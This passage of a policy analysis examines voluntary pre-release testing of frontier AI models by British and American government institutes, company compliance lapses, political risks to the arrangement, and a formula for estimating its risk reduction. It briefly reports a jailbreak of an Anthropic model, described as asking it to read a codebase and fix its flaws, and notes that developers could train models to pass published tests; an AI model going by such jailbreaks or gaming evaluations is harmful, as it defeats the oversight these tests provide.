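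It is unclear whether these companies broke a promise, because accounts of the Bletchley summit differ. The statement they joined there commits them to very little, but another UK government paper says that countries and companies agreed to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. Some readers of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter doubted that a firm commitment had existed, and its author rewrote the opening to set out the evidence more carefully. Yet when journalists asked the companies why they had not shared their models, none seems to have replied that it had made no firm commitment. They probably broke an informal understanding whose details nobody had written down.

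The American record is easier to date. After Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, the institute announced no other agreements for 20 months, then announced three on the same day. NIST said at the time that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That total includes tests done after release, so it does not show how many models the institute tested before release, or whether the three new signatories had shared any before they signed.

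Microsoft announced agreements with both institutes. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes plans to work with the British institute on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and on how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations. It does not say that the British institute will get Microsoft's models before the public does.

Quartz (2026), citing The New York Times, reported in June 2026 that Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement and that officials were pressing it to sign. Meta said it hoped to do so soon. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August Meta joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in accepting a White House framework under which developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials from several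 parts of the government will run the framework's reviews, so accepting it is not the same as signing an agreement with the institute.

Meta also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary safety commitments. The signatories have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Auditors paid by a developer may do useful work, but hiring them doesn't give a government institute any access.

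Chinese developers have not joined the arrangement. China signed the general declaration at Bletchley, but the UK government's statement on testing names neither China nor any Chinese company. The institutes study Chinese models after release, when anyone can download them. The August framework is unlikely to change this, because it appears to leave out open-weight models. Nolan notes that this would exempt the releases that most worry the US government, which come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. So far, early access has come mainly from American companies that keep the weights of their best models private.

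### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind may have been the first company to give the British institute early access, but it did not do so every time. Its best-known lapse came in 2025, a year after it made further promises at an AI summit in Seoul. Fortune (2025) reports that Google promised there to publish its models' capabilities and limits and to be open about its risk assessments.

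Two of the Seoul commitments relate to outside testing. Before deploying a model, developers should assess its risks and consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". They should also explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone, free of charge, on 25 March 2025. It published no safety report. Its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the model was an "experimental" release, although Google had by then offered it to hundreds of millions of users. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group that led the protests, records what followed:

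- On 9 April, Google did not answer a journalist's direct questions about whether the British institute had been involved in testing.
- On 16 April, it published a short safety report that did not mention outside testing.
- On 28 April, it added that "third party external testers" had taken part, but did not name them.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments. A spokesperson replied that the company's models undergo rigorous checks, including by the British institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google also told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it on 25 March. The spokesperson's reply was accurate, but anyone who read it alone would probably have assumed that the institute tested the model before its release.

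The critics have a strong case about disclosure, because Google took five months to explain the institute's role. Their case about access is weaker because the Seoul commitments let a company decide when an external evaluation is appropriate, so Google could skip a government test before launch without breaching their wording. PauseAI itself alleges an explicit breach only of the duty to explain who took part. If Google broke a promise about early access, it was the promise it made in 2023.

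Google's updated report described significant improvements in areas such as hacking, which Google judged not yet dangerous. If Google was right, the missing British test did little harm. But Google was judging its own product, and the institute had no chance to disagree before the launch.

Google DeepMind later gave the institute early access to Gemini 3. The parliamentarians' letter may have encouraged this, or the earlier lapse may have resulted from one rushed launch. Either way, a company that had once given early access could not be relied on to do so again for its next important model. Anthropic's refusal to share Mythos 5.1 has since been another example of this.

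Other developers were also slow to publish safety information in 2025. TIME reports that OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and that xAI had still not published one for Grok 4, released in July. These failures to inform the public are weak evidence about whether a government institute had seen the products before release.

### Imitation, pressure or self-interest

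Later signatories may have copied the first ones, governments may have pushed all the companies to sign, or each company may have decided that testing was good for business. Each explanation predicts a different order of events.

If companies were copying each other, one would agree to testing first, and its rivals would follow once they saw that it had gained or at least not suffered. Their timing would depend more on how the first company fared than on political events.

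The American record does not look much like this. Anthropic and OpenAI signed on the same day, so neither visibly led the other. Their rivals had still not joined when the institutes published the joint tests of late 2024, or when both companies publicly praised the collaboration in September 2025. Almost eight months after that, three rivals joined at once. In Britain, Google DeepMind seems to have led, which makes it hard to say simply that Anthropic and OpenAI set the example and Google followed.

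The example of earlier signatories probably made joining easier. NIST says that the 2026 agreements build on the earlier ones, and a company's lawyers are likely to approve an arrangement more quickly if two competitors have worked under it for nearly two years. That example may also have mattered more for the last company than for the ones before it. By June 2026, The Next Web (2026) described Meta as "conspicuously outside" an arrangement that its peers had accepted. Google was not conspicuous in that way in September 2024, because most of the industry was still outside.

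If government pressure led companies to agree to testing, they would join in groups, around the time of official announcements or threats. A holdout would sign after officials had singled it out. Companies would also cooperate most with the government that has the most power over them.

The record fits much of this. The British prime minister announced the 2023 promises, and other groups of companies made commitments at the Bletchley and Seoul summits and at the White House. Officials pressed Meta by name in June 2026, and it accepted the framework in August. Companies have also tended to favour the government nearest to them. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, shared a model with the British institute before its American rivals did. Meta said openly in 2024 that it answered to American rules. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British in 2026 but still let comparable American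 organisations use it.

The agreements of May 2026 are harder to interpret. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), they came one day after reports that the administration was considering requiring developers to clear new models with the government. Three large companies cannot negotiate agreements in a day, so the reports did not cause the agreements. The executive order that created the voluntary review period came four weeks later, so it could have influenced only Meta. But the companies may well have known what officials were considering before journalists did.

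Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, four weeks before the three companies signed, and the government had reacted with alarm. Officials then had a reason to ask for early access, and developers had a reason to expect stricter rules if they refused. If that is why the three companies signed, Anthropic influenced them more by building a model that alarmed the government than by signing its own agreement in 2024, and it would be odd to credit Anthropic for their tests on that basis.

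Pressure was milder in August 2024, but developers still faced some. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter had described a proposal by four American senators that year to require licences for developers of frontier models, and a California bill that would have exposed developers to lawsuits for breaking its safety rules. A company that expected regulation had a reason to show that voluntary testing could work.

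A company acting on commercial interest would sign a testing agreement if the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, whatever its rivals or the government did. It would also be tempted to skip a test when a launch was urgent.

Microsoft gives reasons of this kind. It says that the institutes and the agencies they work with have national security expertise that nobody else has, and that rigorous testing builds trust in advanced AI. Customers may come to value the government's involvement too. Nolan reports that some makers of open-weight models fear the August framework will push customers towards "government-approved" closed models. That fear makes sense only if a government review helps to sell a model.

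Commercial interest may also explain Meta's change of position. Meta used to publish the weights of its Llama models. In April 2026 it released a proprietary model, Muse Spark, and by June it was negotiating with the American institute. A company that sells access to a closed model has more to gain from reassuring its customers. But the change in business strategy and the pressure from officials came at almost the same time, so the two explanations cannot be separated in Meta's case.

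The lapses are most consistent with commercial interest. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, it posted that it wanted to get the model into more people's hands as soon as possible. In 2024, people at the developers had already named slower launches as a reason to avoid government tests. But commercial interest does not explain why Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which have different products and customers, all reached the same conclusion in the same week. Something must have affected all three, and the most likely candidates are the arrival of Mythos and Washington's reaction to it. Public statements don't help much in choosing between explanations, because a company that signed under pressure would be unlikely to say so.

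On balance, government pressure best explains the timing, and commercial interest best explains why companies skipped some tests. The evidence that companies imitated their rivals is thin. It would be stronger if Google's records showed that it opened talks with the American institute in autumn 2024, soon after its rivals signed. If the talks began in April 2026, government pressure would be the obvious explanation.

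Anthropic and OpenAI therefore deserve only a little credit for the later American agreements, mainly for showing that a developer could work with the institute without suffering for it. They share that credit with each other and the institute's staff. Neither company can claim to have brought in the other, although each might have hesitated to sign alone.

### Outside testing in the EU code of practice

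The European Union has instead passed a binding law, the AI Act. In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, asks developers to add evaluations by qualified, independent outsiders to their own testing. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator.

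The code reached some companies that the voluntary agreements had missed. Amazon and Mistral signed it, as did Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Developers had a much stronger reason to accept outside testing under the code than at Bletchley, because they had to comply with the Act whether or not they signed. This is further evidence that some companies respond to government pressure but not to their rivals' example.

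The Europeans probably did not take the idea from the American agreements. The EU joined the Bletchley statement on testing in November 2023. It adopted the AI Act, whose preamble mentions independent external testing, in spring 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the American institute.

The agreements could still have influenced the details. While independent experts were drafting the code, between autumn 2024 and July 2025, the American and British institutes published their joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Those reports showed that outsiders could examine an unreleased model and return their findings before launch. The experts could have cited them to a company that called the requirement unworkable, but there is no clear evidence that they did.

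The code also differs from the voluntary agreements in who can do the testing. Under the agreements, a government institute tests the model, but a developer can satisfy the code's requirement by hiring a private evaluator. This is closer to what firms such as Apollo Research were already doing for developers, so private evaluators are at least as likely as the institutes to have influenced the code.

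Hundreds of companies, academics and campaigners commented on drafts of the code, and elected politicians had passed the law behind it. If either Anthropic or OpenAI had refused to share its models in 2024, the drafters could still have drawn on the Act, the other company's tests and the private evaluators. Any one developer therefore deserves almost no counterfactual credit for the European requirement.

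## Whether the arrangement depends on political support

The European code rests on a law, so politicians who wanted to end outside testing would have to change the law. The British and American agreements have no such protection. Officials set up both institutes by administrative decision, and a later government could close them in the same way.

Dependence on political support matters more for some kinds of credit than for others. A flaw that OpenAI repaired in 2025 stays repaired whoever wins the next election. But an agreement also offers the prospect of future tests, which is worth less if the agreement may not last. To use invented numbers, if an agreement lowers risk by 2 basis points in each year it operates and has a 15% chance of lapsing at the end of each year, its expected benefit over five years is about 7.4 basis points instead of 10.

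### Changes of government

The British institute has worked under three prime ministers from two parties. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it, Keir Starmer's Labour government kept it after the 2024 election, and Andy Burnham moved it closer to his own office in July 2026. By then it was testing more of the leading models than it had under Sunak.

Starmer's government renamed the institute but did not treat it as an obstacle to growth. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records Peter Kyle, then the responsible secretary of state, arguing that Britain could not get the economic benefits of AI without mitigating its risks. A minister who believes that has a reason to keep the institute even when his main aim is investment.

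The arrangement faced a harder test in the United States, where Donald Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) write in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the Biden administration had required AI companies to submit safety tests to the government, and that the new administration called this requirement overly burdensome. The voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, then less than five months old, survived.

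The voluntary agreements outlasted the compulsory part of American policy, which ended in a day because a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order without anyone else's consent. Ending the agreements would have gained the government little, and it would have given up access that two companies were still willing to provide.

The institute's future still looked doubtful for several months. Fortune (2025) reported in February that its director, Elizabeth Kelly, was leaving, that NIST had no permanent director either, and that staff faced possible layoffs. When the Commerce Department renamed the institute in June, MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the news as a continuation of the institute's core mission and credited bipartisan support for that continuity. MacKenzie was writing for an advocacy group that wanted the institute to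 survive, but later events mostly supported the claim of continuity. The centre's staff found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent that summer, after the renaming.

According to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, the new terms that both companies later accepted followed directives from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the White House's AI Action Plan. NIST says the centre, now under its third name, is still responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers.

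The centre has had more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department replaced Burns with Chris Fall before Burns had finished joining. Fall resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's officials to the White House.

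The agreements outlasted these departures, but they provide only access. A centre that keeps losing its leaders may be slow to decide what to test and may struggle to get anyone in government to act on the results.

### Institutes without a statute

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including testing by the British institute. One of its criteria is whether an arrangement can weaken gradually under stress, with no single point of failure. The British institute has an obvious one, because no statute established it and it depends on the prime minister's support. Burnham moved it without an act of Parliament, and a less friendly successor could shrink it the same way.

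Ministers have not promised anything firmer when asked. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces the reply from Feryal Clark, a technology minister, who said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use and did not offer the institute any powers. In October a member of the House of Lords asked about binding regulatory functions. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd also pointed to existing regulators, but acknowledged that the most advanced systems pose distinct risks.

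Regulation at the point of use can work well for a tool that reads X-rays, because a medical regulator can check the tool where doctors will rely on it. Such regulation does not help with a general-purpose model that nobody is using yet, the only kind that pre-deployment testing covers.

The American centre has no statute of its own either, although Congress has funded it. The House science committee approved H.R. 9363, a bill to establish the centre in law, in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The vote was 29 to 0, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*. The bill then had to pass the full House and the Senate.

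The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the commerce secretary to establish a centre within NIST, so a secretary could no longer close it at will. Developers would still choose whether to submit their models, and the director would have no power to make or enforce rules. Members considered this text before making their own changes.

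Some of the less prominent clauses would matter more for testing:

- The centre could not publish information that a developer had supplied without the developer's consent, and no American government body could use that information to regulate the developer.
- The director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council.
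- The director could publish evaluations but would not have to.
- The whole section would expire five years after it became law.

The protection for developers' information addresses the worry that companies will tell testers less if a regulator might use what they disclose against them. Including the director in White House discussions would address the problem of June 2026, when the centre was only peripherally involved in decisions about models it had the expertise to judge. But an administration could still keep findings secret.

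Congress seems to agree that the centre should exist, but not on how big it should be. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, less than the $26 million that the Institute for Progress estimates for a minimal version. This would only permit the spending, and Congress would have to provide the money separately. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the $20 million figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the committee text's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts.

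### The order of June 2026

The Trump administration had called safety reporting a burden, but within 18 months it wanted to see new models early. Axios described the May 2026 agreements as a sharp change from the White House's earlier pursuit of rapid innovation without guardrails. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two Silicon Valley figures, had shaped the administration's AI agenda, but by mid-June Sacks had stepped back from daily work and Krishnan was preparing to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

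Trump was due to sign a broad order on AI on 21 May. He postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. On 2 June he signed a narrower version, which Mitchell (2026) describes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.

That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified method for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

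News reports usually describe this as 30 days before release. The difference matters because developers now often show a powerful model to selected customers weeks before the public gets it. If a company planned a private preview on 1 March and a public launch on 1 April, the government could see the model from the end of January. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model two days before the preview would also be within the order's terms, though that would leave too little time for the thorough tests the British institute describes.

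The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work under the order. They only have to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, and CAISI has no role of its own. The order's tests cover only cyber capabilities, while CAISI's mandate also includes biology and chemistry.

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should learn. The pause was either short or incomplete, because NIST's page about the centre lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the reported instruction.

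Reports on Chinese models may be politically safer than reports on American ones. In its letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) praised the centre for publicly showing how Chinese models compare with American ones. A report that an American company's safeguards had failed would be less welcome to an administration that wants American AI to dominate.

### Withdrawals and limited releases

On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order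 unprecedented.

The legal power came from export controls, the rules that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The order of 2 June expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, but that limit applies only to the order's section on frontier models. The order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact.

Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. The letter gave no details, and the government supplied only verbal evidence. However, Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed led to the directive. The government may have known something more serious that it could not share, so Anthropic's account should not settle whether the order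 was justified.

The episode does show that early testing gave Anthropic no protection. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none of them had found a universal jailbreak. A developer that hoped to earn the government's confidence by cooperating would have found this discouraging.

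The government first let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, then withdrew the controls altogether, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

While the controls were still in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave about 20 companies access to the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*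 (2026). It had been showing the model to officials for a month.

OpenAI had not concluded that GPT-5.6 was too dangerous to release. In the company's own tests, the strongest version, Sol, found bugs in two web browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack, so it stayed below OpenAI's "Critical" level. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents the limits as a short-term step at the government's request. The company says this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

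Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But a request is harder to decline when the people making it have just shut down a competitor's best product. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, complained of informal licensing "with no consistent rules". An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, also describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

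A written framework might have settled some of these complaints. The administration finished one by its August deadline, after three AI companies had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It was supposed to cover how the government would protect a developer's secrets and which partners would get early access. But the order did not require officials to publish the framework, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out, and they chose not to. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the framework was still unpublished.

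Classifying the tests themselves is justified, because a developer could train its model to pass published tests and a hostile state could learn from them what American officials fear. Neither reason justifies classifying the minimum length of a test or the way a company can appeal. Unless those terms are public, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that joined the framework gave the government 30 days with its model or an afternoon.

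### How political change could weaken testing

The institutes could lose their access to models before deployment, they could keep it but stop testing for some dangers, or developers could lose the choice of whether to submit models for testing. The credit a developer gets should change differently in each case, and some cases are more likely than others.

No change of government has yet ended early access in either country. The clearest loss of access so far resulted from a developer's decision, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute in September 2026. Nobody has publicly connected that decision with Burnham taking office two months earlier.

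British access does depend on American politics, however. Read literally, the June directive barred the British institute's foreign staff from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 along with everyone else. They had already had some time with both models, but if the Commerce Department had sent the directive a few weeks earlier, it could have stopped the British tests even though Britain and Anthropic both wanted them. Nearly all the models the institute receives early come from American companies, or in Google DeepMind's case from a British subsidiary of one, so no British law could fully remove this risk.

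A change in political support could change what the tests cover, and to some extent this has already happened. The US mandate of 2025 concentrates on cyber attacks, biology and chemistry, and omits loss of human control. The June order covers only cyber attacks. H.R. 9363 would add radiological and nuclear threats. It would also let officials define which AI systems the centre examines, so a future administration could widen the centre's work or narrow it again without a new law.

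The narrower focus has some advantages. A centre with $10 million a year cannot test for everything, and it is easier to check whether a model can break into a network than whether it would resist human control. The British institute still tests how models behave when they work alone, so a developer that cooperates with both institutes partly makes up for the omission. But a test may not cover all the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. If a third of a model's risk came from loss of control and nobody tested for that, perfect testing and repairs for the other risks would still leave that third in place.

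Britain's reorganisation could also change what its institute looks for. The UK government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, together with AI strategy and the spread of AI through the civil service, while a new AI taskforce at the centre of government pursues growth. Being closer to the prime minister helps the institute get his attention. But the testers now sit alongside officials whose success depends on people using more AI, and a finding that a popular model was unsafe would be awkward for those officials. There is no sign yet that the institute is holding back, as it has continued to publish alarming results since the move, including those on the Zero Energy network.

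**Developers lose the choice over testing.** This is the most likely of the three outcomes in the United States, and it arguably happened in June 2026. Officials can now delay a launch that worries them, so a developer that submits its model under that threat earns less credit.

The British tests have therefore become a better sign of a developer's willingness. Britain cannot block a launch, and a company risks far less by withholding a model from it, as Anthropic has shown. A developer that gives both governments early access is probably acting more freely in Britain's case.

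Pressure could also make developers less frank. A company that tells officials its model can break into well-protected networks gives them a reason to restrict it. There is some evidence against this fear. In August 2026, two months after the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out its own "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra, and it released the model in September. This disclosure shows that the events of June did not silence every developer, though it does not show that other companies are equally open.

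### Whether to make testing compulsory

Anthropic objected to the June directive, but its statement that day supported letting the government block unsafe releases, provided that a law set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing laws that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. Under his proposal, the government could also block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause in AI development.

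In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture". The term describes companies bending regulation to serve their own interests, often by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. If compulsory testing cost each developer $30 million a year, a company with revenue of $30 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on testing, while a company with revenue of $60 million would spend 50%.

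The charge deserves serious attention, even though the proposal would bind Anthropic too. Rules aimed at frontier models would spare most small companies, which build products on other people's models. They would fall hardest on a challenger about to catch up with the leaders, and on developers that publish their models' weights, since those developers earn less from each model. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Leading companies would agree like this if the danger were real, but also if the rules suited them.

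But the existing system is at least as open to capture as the one Amodei proposes. Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the August framework, a source told Fortune (2026), and smaller developers worry that such frameworks will entrench the dominant ones. A start-up that has never seen a framework can't argue about its thresholds or sue if officials misapply it, as it could with a published law.

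Sacks could reply that he wants less control of either kind, and his reported part in narrowing the May order is consistent with that. But ten days after Trump signed the narrower order, the Commerce Department used a different power to take two models off the market. An administration frightened by a new model will probably act whether or not it has a suitable law, so the realistic alternative to a testing law may be more improvisation.

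The case for a law is therefore stronger, as long as lawmakers take the danger of capture seriously. They could apply it only to models above a published level of capability, have the government pay for the tests, and assign the testing to an institute that does not depend on developers for its income. Sacks's accusation would look much stronger if Anthropic lobbied against such terms, and would have little support if the company accepted them.

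If a law required testing, developers would get no credit for taking a test that all their competitors also had to take, although a company that had helped to pass the law could claim a small share of the credit for its benefits. Developers would keep the credit for their earlier voluntary tests. Testing would be more secure than it is now, but how secure would depend on the kind of law. A new president can revoke a duty created by executive order on the first day in office, as happened with the last one. Congress would have to vote to repeal a statute, but it could also keep the statute and give the testers too little money to do their work.

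## Turning the evidence into an estimate

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much voluntary government testing lowers the risk of a catastrophe. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) came closest in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a survey of 76 specialists about 27 safety measures. Depending on the type of risk, 62% to 87% of the specialists agreed that outside audits before deployment would effectively reduce it, but those percentages don't measure how large a reduction they expected. The survey also assumed that the law would require the audits and competent regulators would oversee them, neither of which is true of the voluntary agreements.

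One can still build an estimate from smaller judgements, as safety engineers do. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the method to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactors, which split a serious accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the results. They warn that the method suits AI less well, because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail but nobody can do that for a general-purpose model. Splitting up the problem at least helps two people who disagree about the answer find the judgement they disagree about.

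### A formula for the direct benefit

The direct benefit of a test is the risk that disappears because the institute found a flaw and the developer repaired it. Five numbers determine it:

direct benefit = R × f × q × u × a

- R is the chance that the developer's models cause a catastrophe within a year if nobody repairs the flaws they have when the institute receives them.
- f is the share of that risk that comes from flaws a test could catch.
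- q is the chance that the institute finds such a flaw.
- u is the chance that nobody else would have found it in time.
- a is the chance that the developer fixes it.

Suppose R is 1%, f is 0.2, q is 0.5, u is 0.3 and a is 0.8. Over 10,000 years, there would be a catastrophe in 100 of them. In 20 of those 100, the cause is a flaw that a test could catch. The institute finds the flaw in 10 of those 20, and in 3 of those 10 nobody else would have found it in time. The developer fixes it in 80% of those 3 cases, so testing prevents 2.4 catastrophes in 10,000 years, a benefit of 2.4 basis points a year.

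An easy mistake is to take R from a published forecast of AI catastrophe. Such forecasts generally already allow for the repairs that developers and others will make, so multiplying by u deducts those repairs a second time and makes the estimate too low.

The value of u is just as easy to get wrong, because it should describe only the flaws that the institute finds. Suppose half of all flaws are easy to find and half are hard. The institute finds 90% of the easy ones, and other people would have missed 5% of those. It finds 10% of the hard ones, and other people would have missed 55% of those. Averaged over all flaws, q is 0.5 and u is 0.3, as before. But most of the flaws the institute finds are easy ones, and other people would have missed only 10% of what it finds. The right value of u is therefore 0.1, which cuts the benefit from 2.4 basis points to 0.8.

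Jackson and colleagues make the same criticism of some simple models of cyber risk, which treat factors as independent when they are not. They discuss Bayesian networks as a remedy. In these causal diagrams, the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. A network for government testing could have separate branches for easy and hard flaws, but somebody would still have to supply the probabilities.

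### Three invented cases

The table holds R at 1% and varies the other four inputs. All the inputs are invented to show how the formula behaves, so the middle case is not a finding about any real developer.

| Case | f | q | u | a | Direct benefit, in basis points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| High | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 15.1 |

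The high estimate is about 300 times the low one, although none of the inputs looks absurd. Between the two cases, f rises eightfold, u sixfold, q three and a half times, and a less than twofold. Together, f and u produce a 48-fold difference, and q and a multiply that by about six.

Changing one input at a time gives the same ranking. With the other inputs at their middle values, the benefit goes from 0.6 to 4.8 basis points as f moves across its range. The benefit goes from 0.8 to 4.8 for u, from about 1 to 3.4 for q, and from 1.5 to 2.7 for a.

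More evidence that developers fix what the institutes report would therefore change the estimate very little. Knowing how much the institutes' discoveries overlap with those of other testers would help much more. If that information narrowed u to between 0.25 and 0.35, the 300-fold spread would shrink to about 70-fold. f is harder to estimate because it depends on how a catastrophe would happen. It is high if the main danger is a public model that helps a stranger make a weapon, and low if it is a model that staff are already using inside the company.

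The middle case is also a poor guide to the average. Someone who gives the low case a 25% chance, the middle case 50% and the high case 25% should expect a benefit of about 5 basis points, twice the middle figure, and nearly all of the difference comes from the high case. A sceptic who thinks the benefit is probably tiny can therefore still arrive at a respectable average if they allow a one-in-four chance that they are badly wrong.

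### Where R and q could come from

Forecasts of catastrophe differ almost as much as the three cases do. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026 about the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 0.08% chance by the end of 2030 if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. Spread evenly over that period, those forecasts come to about 0.02% and 0.2% a year.

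*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a lower threshold for harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. It reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. On average, they put the probability of such harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities at 21.5% over five years, or nearly 5% a year, if nobody takes additional precautions. Even with practical precautions, the average stayed above 10% over five years. Saeri, Graham and colleagues caution that these figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

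With the middle values for the other inputs, an R of 0.02% gives a direct benefit of about 0.05 basis points, and an R of 5% gives 12. Much of that gap comes from different definitions of a catastrophe, so a credit in basis points means little without a definition. Both surveys also cover AI from every developer, but a single company should get credit only for reducing its own part of the risk.

For q, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a mathematical model. They place a model's abilities on a single scale of danger and ask how likely a set of tests is to reveal that it has passed a chosen threshold. In the simplest version, the tests are equally sensitive at every point on the scale, and the chance of detection is

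q = 1 − e^(−kd)

where d is how far the model has gone past the threshold, k is the sensitivity of the tests, and e is about 2.718. If k is 0.7, the tests catch a model that is half a unit past the threshold about 30% of the time. They catch one that is a full unit past it 50% of the time, and one that is two units past it 75% of the time.

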